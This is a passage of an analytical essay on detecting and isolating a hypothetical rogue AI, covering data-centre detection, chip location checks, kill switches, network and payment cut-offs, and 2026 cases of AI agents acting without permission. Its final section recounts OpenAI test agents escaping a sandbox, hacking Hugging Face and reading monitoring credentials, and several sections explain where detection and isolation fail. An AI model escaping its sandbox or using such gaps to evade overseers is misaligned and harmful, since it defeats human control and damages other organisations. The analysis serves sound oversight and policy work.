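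The reason is cooling. Almost all the electricity that goes into a chip comes out as heat, and a large data centre needs conspicuous equipment to get rid of it. Koopmanschap and Barten compare three sizes:

| H100-equivalents | Continuous power | Typical cooling | How it looks from outside |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers | Unusual for a building of its size |
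| 1,000 | 1 MW | Air-cooled chillers | Similar to a hospital, hotel or supermarket |
| 100 | 100 kW | Ordinary air-conditioning units | Fits in a 12-metre container, with no distinctive feature |

A site with 10,000 H100-equivalents can fit into about 2,000 square metres. In the United States, only 3% of commercial buildings below about 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, so a row of towers beside a building that small is suspicious. The smallest sites in the table use the same kind of air-conditioning units as 43% of American commercial buildings. There are also more sites to check as the size falls. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centres worldwide above 10 megawatts, compared with 10,000 to 30,000 above 100 kilowatts.

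The 10-megawatt threshold is based on a small test. In 2025, Joshua Clymer built a classifier, a program that sorts data centres from other buildings. It recognised every data centre in the sample above 10 megawatts and missed all four below, which had capacities of 0.5, 0.5, 1.2 and 3.2 megawatts. The sample apparently had nothing between 3.2 and 10 megawatts, so the test can't show where in that range the classifier stops working.

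Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that the threshold comes from this single analysis. They say that more effort might reveal smaller sites and that intelligence agencies may do better than public researchers. But deliberate concealment makes detection harder at every size, so they say nobody can rule out hidden facilities of 10,000 or even 100,000 H100-equivalents, although hiding the larger size would be difficult.

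The warehouse is far below all these sizes. At the same ratio of power to chips, an eight-chip server draws about 8 kilowatts, roughly as much as three or four electric ovens. Improving the classifier is unlikely to make such a small load detectable through a roof.

However, a somewhat larger site might be easier to pick out in a collapsed state. The comparison with hotels and supermarkets assumes that many buildings have constant power and cooling. In a town with a few hours of electricity a day, fewer buildings use 100 kilowatts around the clock, though a hospital or an aid agency's compound might also run generators all night. Nobody seems to have tested whether satellites could find a site this way, and an analyst would first need a reason to look at that town.

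Other ways of searching for chips need more local help. For example, getting electricity records requires a utility's cooperation, and the town's power company can provide little help.

Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, recommend focusing on chips and their supply chain rather than relying on finding secret data centres. They note that developers can increasingly spread one training run over many sites, which makes any single building less important. Searching for chips avoids the problem that data centres can look like ordinary buildings, but it works only if each chip can report its location.

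### Timing a signal

One way to check a chip's location is to send it a message and time the reply. No signal can travel faster than a known limit, so the time it takes to go there and back sets a maximum distance:

distance ≤ signal speed × round-trip time ÷ 2

Light in an optical fibre travels about 200,000 kilometres per second. If a reply arrives after 10 milliseconds, the signal can have travelled at most 2,000 kilometres there and back, so the chip is no more than 1,000 kilometres away. It may be much closer, because cable detours and network equipment delay the reply.

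A circle with a radius of 1,000 kilometres covers about 3.1 million square kilometres, almost the area of India. Several servers in different places can narrow the area, since the chip must be where all their circles overlap. The method works best with a server close to the chip and a direct connection between them.

Even then, this method is far too imprecise to identify an address. Each extra millisecond in the round trip adds 100 kilometres to the maximum distance. To place a chip within 50 metres, the checker would have to account for every delay to within half a millionth of a second, and delays in ordinary internet traffic vary by far more than that. Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) reports that CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, puts the accuracy at about 20 miles at best. A circle of that radius covers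 more than 3,200 square kilometres, an area larger than Luxembourg.

The town would be a difficult case because there may be no suitable server within hundreds of kilometres and the warehouse uses a satellite link. Radio signals travel through space at about 300,000 kilometres per second, so the same 10-millisecond reply would allow a distance of up to 1,500 kilometres. The trip up to the satellite and back adds further delay, which loosens the limit even more.

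For export controls, knowing a chip's rough location is often enough. If a chip that should be in Malaysia responds from somewhere near Shanghai, it has clearly been moved. For a rogue AI, a rough location could show that a chip sold to a company in one country is now in a country whose government has collapsed, and investigators might trace the original buyer through its serial number. That would be a valuable clue to who supplied the warehouse, but someone would still have to search a large area to find it.

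The check also depends on the chip's reply being genuine. Each chip signs its reply with a secret digital key, and Scher and Thiergart warn that anyone who extracted the key could fake the chip's location. They think chips probably need better protection against tampering before governments can rely on such checks. A chip with no internet connection sends no reply at all, which may show the maker that the chip is missing but not where it has gone.

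### Tracking in law and in practice

American lawmakers have spent more than a year trying to make location checks compulsory. The Chip Security Act would require chip makers to build location verification into advanced chips before exporting them, according to Reuters' *U.S. lawmakers introduce bill to address AI chip smuggling* (2025). The Standard's *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips* reports that makers would also have to notify the government if they suspected chips had reached prohibited users.

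Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) lists three forms of verification that would comply with the draft bill: inspections of the facility, statements by the company, or signals from the chips themselves. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, a campaign group that supports the bill, presents this flexibility as an advantage for customers who keep their machines offline. It is less helpful for catching a rogue AI, because an inspector can't safely visit the warehouse where the AI runs and a statement is only as reliable as the person who makes it. Only the signals might work.

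The industry has disputed whether the signals are practical. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But according to Newsroom America, Bill Foster, a congressman and physicist who co-sponsored the bill and once designed chips, said Nvidia's representatives had told him privately, but never in writing, that they could do it. Nvidia did not respond to requests for comment.

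The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* reports that by November 2026 the bill was part of the Senate's version of the annual defence bill. Eastland writes that congressional leaders cleared it for the defence bill's final version in early December. The bill would direct the Commerce Department to require either location tracking or inventory monitoring for advanced chips sent abroad. Like the AI Overwatch Act, it had not yet become law.

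Shortly before that, on 30 November, Nvidia said it would require neoclouds outside the United States to use Fleet Intelligence, its free monitoring software (Martin, 2026, *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*). The software already monitors more than 100,000 data-centre chips. Even if each were worth three H100s, they would amount to less than 2% of the 20.2 million H100-equivalents in Epoch AI's count. Nvidia gave no start date for the requirement, and TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* notes that it disclosed no penalty for companies that fail to comply.

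Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence began as a maintenance tool. Nvidia says the operator installs a small program on each server, and the program sends data about the chips' temperature, power use and faults to an online service. The program can read this information but can't change how the server is set up. When Nvidia announced the tool, PC Guide's *Nvidia can now track the location of AI GPUs* reported, citing Reuters, that the tool would estimate a chip's location from signal delay, about as accurately as services that estimate a user's location from an internet address.

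The software can also confirm cryptographically that a chip is genuine and that nobody has tampered with its settings. This check works only on Nvidia's Blackwell and Vera Rubin chips. The H100 belongs to the older Hopper generation, so a server like the one in the example would not support it.

Software that the operator installs is a poor defence against an operator who wants to hide. The helpers in the warehouse have no reason to install it, and the rule for neoclouds doesn't apply to them. The software could be more useful against the danger that Ilya Sutskever described, in which agents take over a neocloud from inside. Nvidia would have records outside the intruders' reach, and it might notice if thousands of chips stopped reporting or started working at odd hours. But Nvidia has announced the requirement as a measure against smuggling, and someone there would have to be watching for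 intruders to catch them this way.

### Switching chips off

Finding a chip through its maker would be more useful if the maker could then disable it. But Nvidia told Reuters that its chips have no feature that lets Nvidia or anyone else disable them remotely, according to TweakTown's *NVIDIA's new GPU location verification feature for AI GPUs to stop smuggling*. Nvidia repeated this when it introduced its monitoring software, and added that its chips have no tracking hardware.

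Nvidia also argues that chips should not have a remote off-switch. Its *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware* calls such a switch a gift to hackers, because one weakness could expose every chip that has it. Nvidia's chips are in medical scanners, air-traffic radar and self-driving cars as well as AI data centres. The company's main historical example is the Clipper Chip, a 1993 American encryption device that gave the government a way to read protected messages. Researchers found flaws in the system that could have let others tamper with it.

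Nvidia has a commercial reason to say this, since foreign customers may hesitate to buy chips that Washington could turn off. But the security argument is good, especially when the opponent is a rogue AI. An AI skilled at breaking into computers might get control of the switch first, and could use it against hospitals or the people pursuing the AI.

Some people who want international limits on AI accept that risk. Four of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare include kill switches. Three include offline licensing, in which a chip runs only while it has an unexpired licence. A kill switch works only if somebody can identify the right chip and get a command to it, which is impossible if the warehouse is offline. Offline licensing requires neither, so the servers would eventually stop even if nobody knew where they were. However, an attacker might defeat the lock on the chip,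 or a helper might use convincing paperwork to deceive the office that issues licences.

Foster originally wanted something close to this, with rules that would both track chips and keep improperly licensed ones from starting up, according to Reuters' *US lawmaker targets Nvidia chip smuggling*. Congress has not gone that far. *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, explains that the draft Chip Security Act does not mandate kill switches, prohibits features that could disable a chip without due process, and postpones stronger measures, such as slowing chips down, until after a feasibility study. The draft also excludes consumer hardware. If Congress later required licensing, chips already on the market would keep running without it unless their operators agreed to install it.

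## Can foreign network and payment companies isolate a territory without a working government?

Foreign companies may be unable to find the warehouse or switch off its chips, but they could still try to cut off its network link and its money. Governments have already used such companies against targets where the state was weak or absent, notably in Somalia in November 2001 and at the scam compounds on Myanmar's border with Thailand in 2025.

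### How the town reaches the internet

Most people in a town like this would go online through a local carrier, which owns the masts and cables nearby. This carrier buys its connection to the rest of the world from an upstream carrier, often a larger company in another country. The traffic crosses the border by submarine cable, overland fibre or satellite. The AI in the warehouse avoids most of this chain because its own dish connects it directly to the satellite operator.

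A local carrier knows its subscribers and can disconnect one of them or block particular websites. Citizen Lab's *Internet Filtering in a Failed State* (2014) describes Canadian-made filtering equipment on the networks of three Somali providers. At one, Hormuud, the equipment blocked nine of 49 test addresses, including the website of Tor, a tool for hiding one's traffic.

A telecom company in a collapsed state may have to obey whoever can threaten its staff. In January 2014, the armed Islamist group al-Shabaab ordered Somali companies to stop providing mobile and fibre internet. The government urged them to resist. Residents reported that the telecom company Hormuud shut down its data service in areas al-Shabaab held, and the mayor of Mogadishu said the group had threatened to kill Hormuud's employees.

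An upstream carrier can disconnect a whole local carrier at once. Citizen Lab found that Telesom, a carrier in the breakaway region of Somaliland, depended on Djibouti Telecom, in neighbouring Djibouti, for its only link to the wider internet. A Somali news site had reported that Djibouti's government ordered Telesom to block certain websites. Citizen Lab couldn't confirm the blocking, but it concluded that Djibouti Telecom had the leverage to bring it about. Because Djibouti controls this link, a government in Washington or Brussels would have to ask for its help.

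Losing a cable is the least selective kind of cut. In June 2017 southern Somalia went offline, apparently because a commercial ship had severed its submarine cable. AP's *Somalia's internet returns after 3-week outage caused outcry* reports that authorities estimated the cost at about $10 million a day. According to Crisis24's *Somalia* (2017), the outage affected everyone except people with private satellite connections, so it would not have cut off the warehouse. Reuters' *Somalia restores internet connection after weeks of outage* (2017) quotes a police officer who said that militant attacks had dropped while the internet was down. Isolation may have worked as its advocates hope, but one officer's impression of three weeks is weak evidence.

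Satellite operators can cut off service much more precisely. Starlink, SpaceX's satellite internet service, can disable a single terminal by its ID number or block service across a chosen area, according to an Ars Technica report excerpted in Slashdot's *SpaceX Disables 2,500 Starlink Terminals Allegedly Used By Asian Scam Centers*.

### How money reaches the town

The AI also has to use whatever money it holds abroad to pay wages and buy diesel, and such payments ordinarily go through correspondent banks. A small bank can't have branches everywhere, so it keeps an account with a larger foreign bank, its correspondent, which sends and receives payments for it. If the correspondent closes that account, all the small bank's customers lose that route for international payments. Dollar payments usually pass through a bank in the United States, which gives the American government much of its influence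 over international payments.

Card networks such as Visa and Mastercard pass messages between the bank that issued a card and the shop's bank. Few shops in the town would take cards, so losing a card would mainly stop the AI from buying things abroad, such as rented computing.

Stablecoins are digital tokens that an issuer promises to redeem for a fixed sum, usually one dollar each. The holder needs no bank, only a secret key that controls an address on a public ledger. But large issuers such as Tether and Circle wrote their tokens' code so that they can freeze the tokens at any address. They can do this without knowing who the owner is or where he lives, but they must act before he moves the tokens to a new address, which costs almost nothing, or swaps them for bitcoin, which has no issuer to freeze it.

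| Link | Who can cut it | Smallest practical target | What the company must know |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local connection | Local carrier | One subscriber | Which subscriber |
| Upstream connection | Foreign carrier | One network address, which many people may share | Which address |
| Submarine cable | Cable owner | One carrier's capacity | Which carrier |
| Satellite dish | Satellite operator | One dish | The dish's ID or location |
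| Bank transfer | Correspondent bank | One payment | A name or account |
| Card | Issuing bank or card network | One card | The card number |
| Stablecoin | Issuer | One ledger address | The address |

Each company can cut off the AI alone only if someone has already linked it to a particular satellite dish, name or address. Otherwise, the company must either do nothing or cut off a larger group that includes the AI.

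The helpers' wages would be hard to pick out. MERIP's *Financing Terrorism or Survival* (2002) reports that over 80% of the transfers through Somalia's three largest agencies in 2000 averaged no more than $100 a month per household. If each of six helpers received $100 a month from abroad, the payments would look to a payment company like money sent by relatives to six families.

The AI might also avoid these companies. The *9/11 Commission's Al-Barakaat Case Study* describes how hawala brokers move value without wiring money. A broker in one country takes in cash, and a broker in another pays it out. The two brokers settle later by offsetting old debts, trading goods with false invoices or carrying gold. None of this has to go through a foreign bank, but the AI would still need a person abroad to hand cash to the first broker.

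### Somalia, November 2001

After Somalia's central government collapsed in 1991, the country no longer had a banking system, and Al-Barakaat, a money-transfer company, grew in its place. By 2001 it had more than 180 offices in 40 countries and was Somalia's largest telephone company and largest employer.

A Somali in Minneapolis would hand money to an al-Barakaat office, which messaged an office in Mogadishu to pay his relative in cash. The Minneapolis office later wired the day's or week's takings to al-Barakaat's account at a bank in Dubai. The 9/11 Commission staff point out that people commonly called al-Barakaat a hawala, but that its reliance on bank wires made it an ordinary money remitter. It could therefore be cut off at the American banks where its offices deposited cash or at the bank in Dubai.

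US Treasury Secretary Paul O'Neill saw a general weakness in the informal networks he accused of financing terrorism. "Somewhere it must always interface with modern banking and finance," he said, according to a news report that Sterling (2001) posted to a mailing list. This is the provider view, and the government was about to test it on a country with almost no state.

On 7 November 2001 the United States put al-Barakaat on a list of 62 organisations and people it accused of financial links with Osama bin Laden. Federal agents entered eight of its offices in American cities, and the United Arab Emirates froze its accounts and raided four more of its offices. The 9/11 Commission staff put the money frozen at about $1.1 million in the United States and $1 million in the Emirates. MERIP gives a total of $43 million, which is hard to reconcile with the staff's figures.

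Al-Barakaat's international telephone service closed about two weeks later. On 22 November, Pambazuka News (2001) carried a report that the company had shut down the service throughout Somalia after its British and American partners ended the relationship. Those partners operated through Concert, a joint venture of AT&T and British Telecom. The Christian Science Monitor's *Somali banking under scrutiny* reported that 25,000 subscribers lost service. The Committee to Protect Journalists' *Attacks on the Press 2001* gives 45,000, but that figure includes internet customers.

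The country's only internet provider, the Somalia Internet Company, closed at about the same time. Al-Barakaat and two other carriers had set it up in 2000, and InternetNews' *Last African Country Somalia Wires to the Web* describes its connection as a single satellite link of 128 kilobits per second. The company was also on the American list. According to BBC News' *US shuts down Somalia internet* (2001), it reportedly had to close after losing its international gateway. The BBC names AT&T and British Telecom as the operators of the telephone gateway but doesn't identify who cut off the internet.

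The BBC's correspondent in Mogadishu reported that every internet café in Somalia had closed. Two other companies still offered international calls but couldn't cope with the extra traffic. The United Nations, aid agencies and the weak transitional government had all relied on the internet connection. At the end of the year, the Committee to Protect Journalists still couldn't find out whether a new television station in the north-east had opened.

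The loss of money was worse. The government froze about $298,000 that an office owner in Minneapolis held for his customers, many of whom didn't believe his explanation of where it had gone. The Christian Science Monitor reported that al-Barakaat owed $6 million to bank depositors in Mogadishu. United Nations officials said remittances to Somalia had fallen by half, according to VOA.

A Western diplomat predicted that Somalis would find an alternative to al-Barakaat within a week, and some did. The Mogadishu branch of Dahab Shiil, a rival, normally handled $60,000 to $70,000 a day, and by late November it was handling an additional $100,000. Al-Barakaat's managers said they had moved about $140 million a year, or roughly $380,000 a day, so the branch's extra business was equal to about a quarter of what al-Barakaat had lost. But MERIP notes that the loss of al-Barakaat's telephone network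 also hampered rival remittance companies, which needed to send payment instructions.

In a *United Nations press briefing* on 3 December, Randolph Kent, the UN humanitarian coordinator for Somalia, warned of total economic collapse. He blamed the closure along with drought, severe inflation and the Gulf states' ban on Somali livestock exports. Critics objected that he was projecting a few weeks' losses over a whole year. Kent wanted governments to monitor remittances more closely so that families could keep receiving them.

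### The evidence against al-Barakaat

The American authorities had been watching al-Barakaat for years. A bank in Minneapolis began reporting its transfers as suspicious in 1996, and by September 2001 there were hundreds of reports. They described large cash deposits that went straight to one account in the Emirates. According to the 9/11 Commission staff, these records didn't show who ultimately received the money or what it was for. The FBI opened a money-laundering case in 1997 but closed it the following year because it couldn't identify an underlying crime. Foreign banks had the records that supporters of the provider view would expect, but these weren't enough for attribution.

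After the attacks, the Treasury's sanctions office preliminarily approved action against al-Barakaat based on a one-page memo. At the time, its analysts received only about half the relevant intelligence and missed some of the most useful reports. Once they had a case against the parent company, they could add branches from an office list seized in Norway or from a commercial directory, without showing that each branch had financed terrorism. Several FBI field offices asked for another 60 or 90 days to investigate, but the Treasury went ahead.

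Investigators then went to Dubai, where the UAE government gave them full access. They interviewed 23 people, including al-Barakaat's founder, and reviewed about two million pages of records. They found some transactions that the founder couldn't adequately explain, but no direct evidence that the company had financed terrorism. O'Neill had estimated that $25 million a year went from al-Barakaat to terrorist operations, but the investigators found that the company's total profit was about $700,000 a year.

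Al-Barakaat's managers had given The Christian Science Monitor the same profit figure in Mogadishu in November 2001. They had also shown journalists computer records of senders and recipients, and offered to show American officials the same records. The accusation should have looked doubtful even then, because if the company moved $140 million a year and charged 5%, it collected $7 million in fees, much less than the $25 million that officials said it was diverting from those fees.

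The Treasury's analysts disputed the FBI's conclusion and maintained that they had acted on solid intelligence. But intelligence agencies later dropped many of the sources who had linked al-Barakaat to al-Qaeda, over concerns that they had made things up. When the Treasury put the American remittance offices on its list, it had no procedure for taking anyone off. It removed the offices in August 2002, more than nine months after the raids.

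Still, waiting for better evidence gives the target time to move its money. In October 1999 the UN Security Council gave the Taliban 30 days to surrender bin Laden before freezing their assets. According to the 9/11 Commission staff, the Taliban and al-Qaeda used that month to move money from British and German banks to Afghanistan. A rogue AI that learned of a coming freeze could move stablecoins in seconds.

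The closure did little lasting damage to its intended targets. Early intelligence suggested that al-Itihaad al-Islamiya, the Somali Islamist group that al-Barakaat allegedly funded, came under financial pressure but soon found other ways to move money, as the CIA had predicted. The Commission staff found no evidence that the closure had hurt al-Qaeda financially. Al-Barakaat moved to other premises in Dubai and Somalia under a new name.

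Ordinary services took longer to recover. CPJ's *Attacks on the Press 2002* reports that the closure was still limiting Somali journalists' work the next year. Hormuud, now a leading carrier, was founded in 2002, according to GSMA's *Hormuud Telecom*. The company set up a new internet provider with other carriers in 2003, according to the Zimbabwean newspaper The Standard's *We are ready* (2012), and by 2005 Somalia had 22 providers. It is unclear exactly when the public got back online, but the country ended up with many more connections to cut than in 2001.

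### The compounds on Myanmar's border

The companies had a much more visible target in Myanmar, where criminal groups run walled compounds. Workers there, many of them held against their will, cheat people around the world through fake romances and investments. Saudi Gazette's *SpaceX disables thousands of Starlink devices being used by Myanmar scam centers* reports about 30 compounds along the Thai border. Myanmar has been in civil war since a coup in 2021, and militias control much of the border.

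For years the compounds drew power and internet service from Thailand. According to the Stimson Center's *Lifeline or Liability*, Thailand's regulator began reviewing mobile towers near the border in May 2024 to stop their signals from reaching the other side. In February 2025 Thailand cut off electricity and cross-border internet access to five zones that contained compounds. Thai investigators have since found illegal cables running across the border, some of which they discovered because of unexplained surges in internet use.

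The compounds replaced the lost power with diesel generators and the lost internet with Starlink dishes. International Justice Mission, an anti-trafficking group, used phone data to count 2,492 Starlink connections at eight large compounds in April 2025, more than twice as many as a year earlier. Some of that growth must have come before the Thai cuts, since reporters had already seen Starlink in wide use at the compounds by February. But people interviewed for the Stimson Center linked the expansion to the loss of other connections. The replacement was therefore working within about two months of the cuts.

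The crackdown freed some people. eNCA's *SpaceX says 'disabled' 2,500 Starlink devices at Myanmar scam centres* reports that around 7,000 workers went home after February. It also reports that by October, construction at the compounds was continuing quickly and their operators had installed many Starlink receivers.

SpaceX was slow to respond in public. Thai politician Rangsiman Rome appealed to Elon Musk on 4 February 2025, and US senator Maggie Hassan wrote to the company in July. On 21 October, eight and a half months after Rome's appeal, SpaceX announced that it had disabled more than 2,500 Starlink kits near suspected scam centres. The Record's *SpaceX disables more than 2,000 Starlink devices used in Myanmar scam compounds* notes that it was unclear when the company had disabled them. The announcement came just after Myanmar's army said it had raided KK Park, one of the best-known compounds,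 and found about 30 sets of Starlink equipment.

SpaceX didn't need an employee at any of the compounds or permission from Myanmar, where it had no licence to operate. It also avoided blocking the whole country, where doctors and aid workers rely on satellites and 80 of 330 cities lack conventional internet access. This was much more selective than what happened in Somalia, and it was possible because everyone already knew where the compounds were.

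Even so, SpaceX reportedly missed some terminals at KK Park and at another compound, Deko Park. In November the US Justice Department obtained warrants to seize terminals and indicated that SpaceX should disable them. The Stimson Center described the October action as a "one-time interruption" and expected scammers to smuggle in new terminals or move elsewhere. A black market supplies dishes even to countries where Starlink has no licence. Other satellite companies already serve Asia, and several more plan to. Nobody seems to have published a count of the connections that returned in 2026, so the best measure of how quickly the compounds recover is still the two months they took to adapt to Thailand's cuts.

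### Huione and frozen tokens

Many of the scammers laundered what they stole through Huione Group, a Cambodian financial conglomerate that ran a payment service and a Telegram marketplace where merchants offered to launder money. In May 2025 FinCEN, the US Treasury's financial-crimes bureau, said Huione had laundered at least $4 billion since August 2021 and proposed cutting it off from American correspondent accounts. The rule became final in October.

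Telegram acted sooner, removing the marketplace's channels in May. Within weeks, many merchants had moved to rival marketplaces on the same app, including one that Huione already partly owned. The closure disrupted a brand and a set of contacts, but the merchants kept their customers and skills.

Tether's freezes worked more directly. In November 2023, after a months-long investigation with the cryptocurrency exchange OKX, it froze $225 million in tokens linked to a trafficking and scam syndicate in South-East Asia. The owners had held the tokens in private wallets that no bank controlled. In July 2024 Tether also froze about $29 million at an address linked to Huione. But a freeze affects only what an address holds at that moment, and the $4 billion had passed through Huione over several years. Huione later launched its own dollar stablecoin, which it advertised as impossible to freeze.

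A rogue AI would probably have much less money. If it kept $20,000 at one address and paid its helpers from there, a single freeze could leave it with nothing. But somebody would first have to identify the address for the issuer, and investigators are less likely to spend months tracing $20,000 than $225 million.

### What isolation would do to a rogue AI

Suppose the satellite operator learns which dish belongs to the warehouse and turns it off. The servers keep running, and the AI can still give instructions to anyone in the building, but it can no longer break into a foreign network, earn money online or control copies of itself elsewhere. If there are no other copies, the cut-off contains the AI as long as nobody brings in another dish.

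That last condition is hard to meet from abroad. The compounds needed thousands of connections for their workers, while the AI needs only one replacement dish from the black market. The satellite operator might recognise a new dish at the same spot if it watched for one, but a helper could put the dish on another roof and run a cable to the warehouse.

A slow connection would also be enough for many purposes. The 128-kilobit link that once served all of Somalia could carry more than 2,000 words of text per second, which is enough to direct people or other copies of the AI. Copying a 400-gigabyte model over that link would take more than nine months, while a dish that uploads at 20 megabits per second could do it in less than two days. If companies cut the fast connections but missed a slow one, the AI could still give orders, but copying itself out of the territory would be much harder.

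Cutting off the AI's money might do more to shut down the warehouse. A small generator gets about three kilowatt-hours from a litre of diesel, so one eight-chip server drawing 8 kilowatts uses roughly 64 litres a day, not counting cooling. A full 2,000-litre tank could run it for a month. After that, someone would have to buy or donate more fuel. A payment company could therefore stop the machines remotely, but only until a helper found more diesel.

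Isolating the town accomplishes much less if the AI already has copies elsewhere. Al-Barakaat had to find new offices, and the scam operators had to install new equipment or move their workers, but a copy already running on rented chips in another country could simply keep running. Companies would have to find and cut off each copy separately. Isolating the warehouse would still help if it held most of the AI's computing or was the only place from which the AI could restart.

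The lack of a working government did little to limit the companies' ability to act, since AT&T, British Telecom and SpaceX could cut off service without help from anyone in Mogadishu or Myawaddy. It had more effect on what they could find out. The strongest evidence about al-Barakaat came from Dubai, where a functioning government opened the bank's records, and in Myanmar the compounds were too large to hide. The rogue AI's warehouse would be small, its satellite dish would look like a clinic's, and the town might have no official who could tell the two apart.

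With evidence that weak, a company should start with the narrowest cut that might work. If it turned off the clinic's dish by mistake, it could restore service within minutes of a complaint. Disconnecting the town's only carrier wouldn't affect the AI's own dish, but it would cut off the clinic, the aid agencies and the neighbour who might have reported the lights in the warehouse.

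## Who noticed when AI agents acted without permission?

A company can't disconnect an AI that nobody has noticed. In 2026, AI agents got into other organisations' computers several times, often while their developers were training or testing them. Investigators have since learned much about who noticed and when. None of the agents in the table below was a rogue AI in the full sense, because developers could still shut them down once they found out.

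| Agents | First unauthorised act | Who noticed first | When someone identified the agents | Who stopped them | How a government learned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba's ROME | During training | Alibaba Cloud, through its firewall | After researchers checked the alerts against training records | Alibaba | No sign that one did |
| OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face | Internet access on 8 July, entry into Hugging Face on 11 July | Hugging Face, by 13 July | 20 July | Hugging Face on 13 July, OpenAI from 19 July | Hugging Face told law enforcement by 16 July |
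| OpenAI's agent at an Australian Medicare portal | June | OpenAI, in August | August | Unclear | OpenAI reported it on 10 September |
| Anthropic's models at three organisations | April | Anthropic, by July | By July | Unclear | Unclear |
| Several developers' agents at Indian organisations | Unclear | The developers | By mid-October | Unclear | The developers reported it |

As far as anyone has reported, no government noticed any of these cases before the companies did.

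### The Hugging Face intrusion

In the spring and summer of 2026, OpenAI was training and testing a research model it never meant to release. One of the tests, ExploitGym, measures how well an AI can find and use weaknesses in software. OpenAI wanted to keep the agents off the internet during this test, and it ran them without its commercial models' safeguards to measure their full ability. The agents could reach a shared server that supplied software packages. According to OpenAI's August technical report, the agents turned this server into a message board and found ways to reach the internet through it.

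OpenAI's staff saw signs of trouble well before the agents reached Hugging Face. In late May, an internal team saw an agent using the message board and noticed unauthorised internet access. On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alert and responders traced the activity to ExploitGym, but the on-call staff advised that the test could continue. Late on 4 July, the agents' heavy use crashed the server. The next day, responders found that someone had taken administrator control of it, and they rebuilt it. The new server came online early on 6 July, and within 48 hours agents were on the internet again.

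In June, the responders noticed the activity and knew which test it came from, but they misjudged how serious it was. More monitoring would not have fixed that. The trouble in July was partly poor communication. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the leaders handling the crash didn't know the message board existed, although colleagues had seen an agent using it weeks earlier.

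On 9 July the agents took over an application that a customer was running on Modal, a cloud company, and used it as a base for attacking Hugging Face, apparently to find the answers to the test. At 04:38 UTC on Saturday 11 July they extracted the first secrets from Hugging Face's production systems, the machines that run its live service. By that afternoon they were running their own commands there. Schneier (2026), in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face*, quotes the company's reconstruction of about 17,600 actions between 9 and 13 July. According to the daily figures in noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*, 7,677 of them took place on the Saturday.

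Hugging Face discovered the intrusion itself. According to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the company uses language models to sort its security alerts, and a combination of alerts revealed the break-in. Its tools had produced warnings earlier, but noze reports that nobody connected or escalated them in time. The company has since changed its system so that a serious alert reaches a person within minutes on any day of the week, which suggests that the weekend slowed its response. It cut off the intruders on Monday 13 July. The last action it recovered was at 14:14 UTC that day, about 58 hours after the first theft of secrets.

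When Hugging Face announced the break-in on 16 July, it could say that autonomous AI agents had carried out the attack, but not which model they used or who was running them. Its analysts first tried to study the log of more than 17,000 events with commercial AI models, but the providers' safety filters blocked the work because they couldn't distinguish a defender from an attacker. Forlini (2026), in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*, identifies the models as Anthropic's. Hugging Face switched to an open-weight model on its own machines and finished in hours what it says would usually take days. The analysis showed what the agents had done, but still didn't identify who was running them.

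On 17 July OpenAI, as a Hugging Face customer, asked the company whether the intruder had accessed OpenAI's data. At 12:03 UTC on 19 July, OpenAI's monitoring tool flagged unusual activity on OpenAI's own network, where agents were breaking further into the company's systems. Responders began stopping the test at 17:37, about five and a half hours later. In between, the agents read 956 stored secrets, including credentials belonging to the monitoring tool.

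The two investigations came together on 20 July. OpenAI's responders found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had been keeping in an account at another company, which OpenAI calls only "Organization 1". When they contacted Hugging Face, they learned that it had already replaced two of those credentials. Hugging Face had also found the same outside account and the address of OpenAI's package server. OpenAI announced its involvement the next day.

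Reuters' *OpenAI failed to detect rogue AI agent for days, sources say* (2026) reported that OpenAI noticed nothing until well after Hugging Face had contained the threat and the FBI had been alerted. According to Seetharaman, Satter and Cai, OpenAI said the report contained inaccuracies but didn't specify them. The dates OpenAI published in August largely support Reuters, although they show that some of its staff had seen earlier signs. Hugging Face had told law enforcement by 16 July. It is unclear exactly when the FBI learned of the attack, but nothing suggests that it found out by itself.

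Cleaning up took longer than stopping the test. By 23 July OpenAI's staff had reported that every workload using the research model's family was shut down, but on 29 July they found another version still running. They had missed it even though OpenAI owned the machines and had the records. Someone trying to verify that a rogue AI was gone would usually have much less access and information.

### The companies in between

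The agents used accounts at four outside services, according to *The runaway OpenAI models that hacked Hugging Face also breached a customer* (Nolan, 2026). They relayed traffic through one account, stored data in another, and only looked around in the other two. This is a small test of the view that catching a rogue AI depends on global companies, because the four services were in the same position as a cloud company when an AI takes over a customer's account.

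None of the companies seems to have noticed the agents. Modal's chief technology officer told Nolan that a customer had published an application that let anyone on the internet run code in it. Modal's *A note on the Hugging Face agent incident* says the agents did not compromise the company's platform and advises customers to protect applications like this one. It does not claim that Modal spotted the agents, which first ran code in the application on 9 July and were still using it on 12 July. Hugging Face, which the agents were attacking, found the application and retrieved some of their logs from it while stopping the attack.

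At Organization 1, the agents started storing files on 9 July, and OpenAI identified the account only after its own alert ten days later. OpenAI later said it would notify the owners of all four services, which suggests some of them didn't yet know.

Modal deserves little of the blame for this. Its customer had invited strangers to run code, so a stranger's code looked like normal use. The agents were also there for only a few days, and a cloud company would have more chances to notice an AI that stayed for months. But a rogue AI could look for other applications that let strangers run code, and the cloud company would again have little reason to suspect anything.

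The services were more useful once someone else had noticed the attack. Hugging Face used the logs from the application on Modal to reconstruct what the agents had done, and the files at Organization 1 led OpenAI to Hugging Face. This fits the record-keeping role that Heim and colleagues propose for cloud companies. A provider's data can make attribution possible even if the provider noticed nothing odd.

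### Victims who noticed nothing

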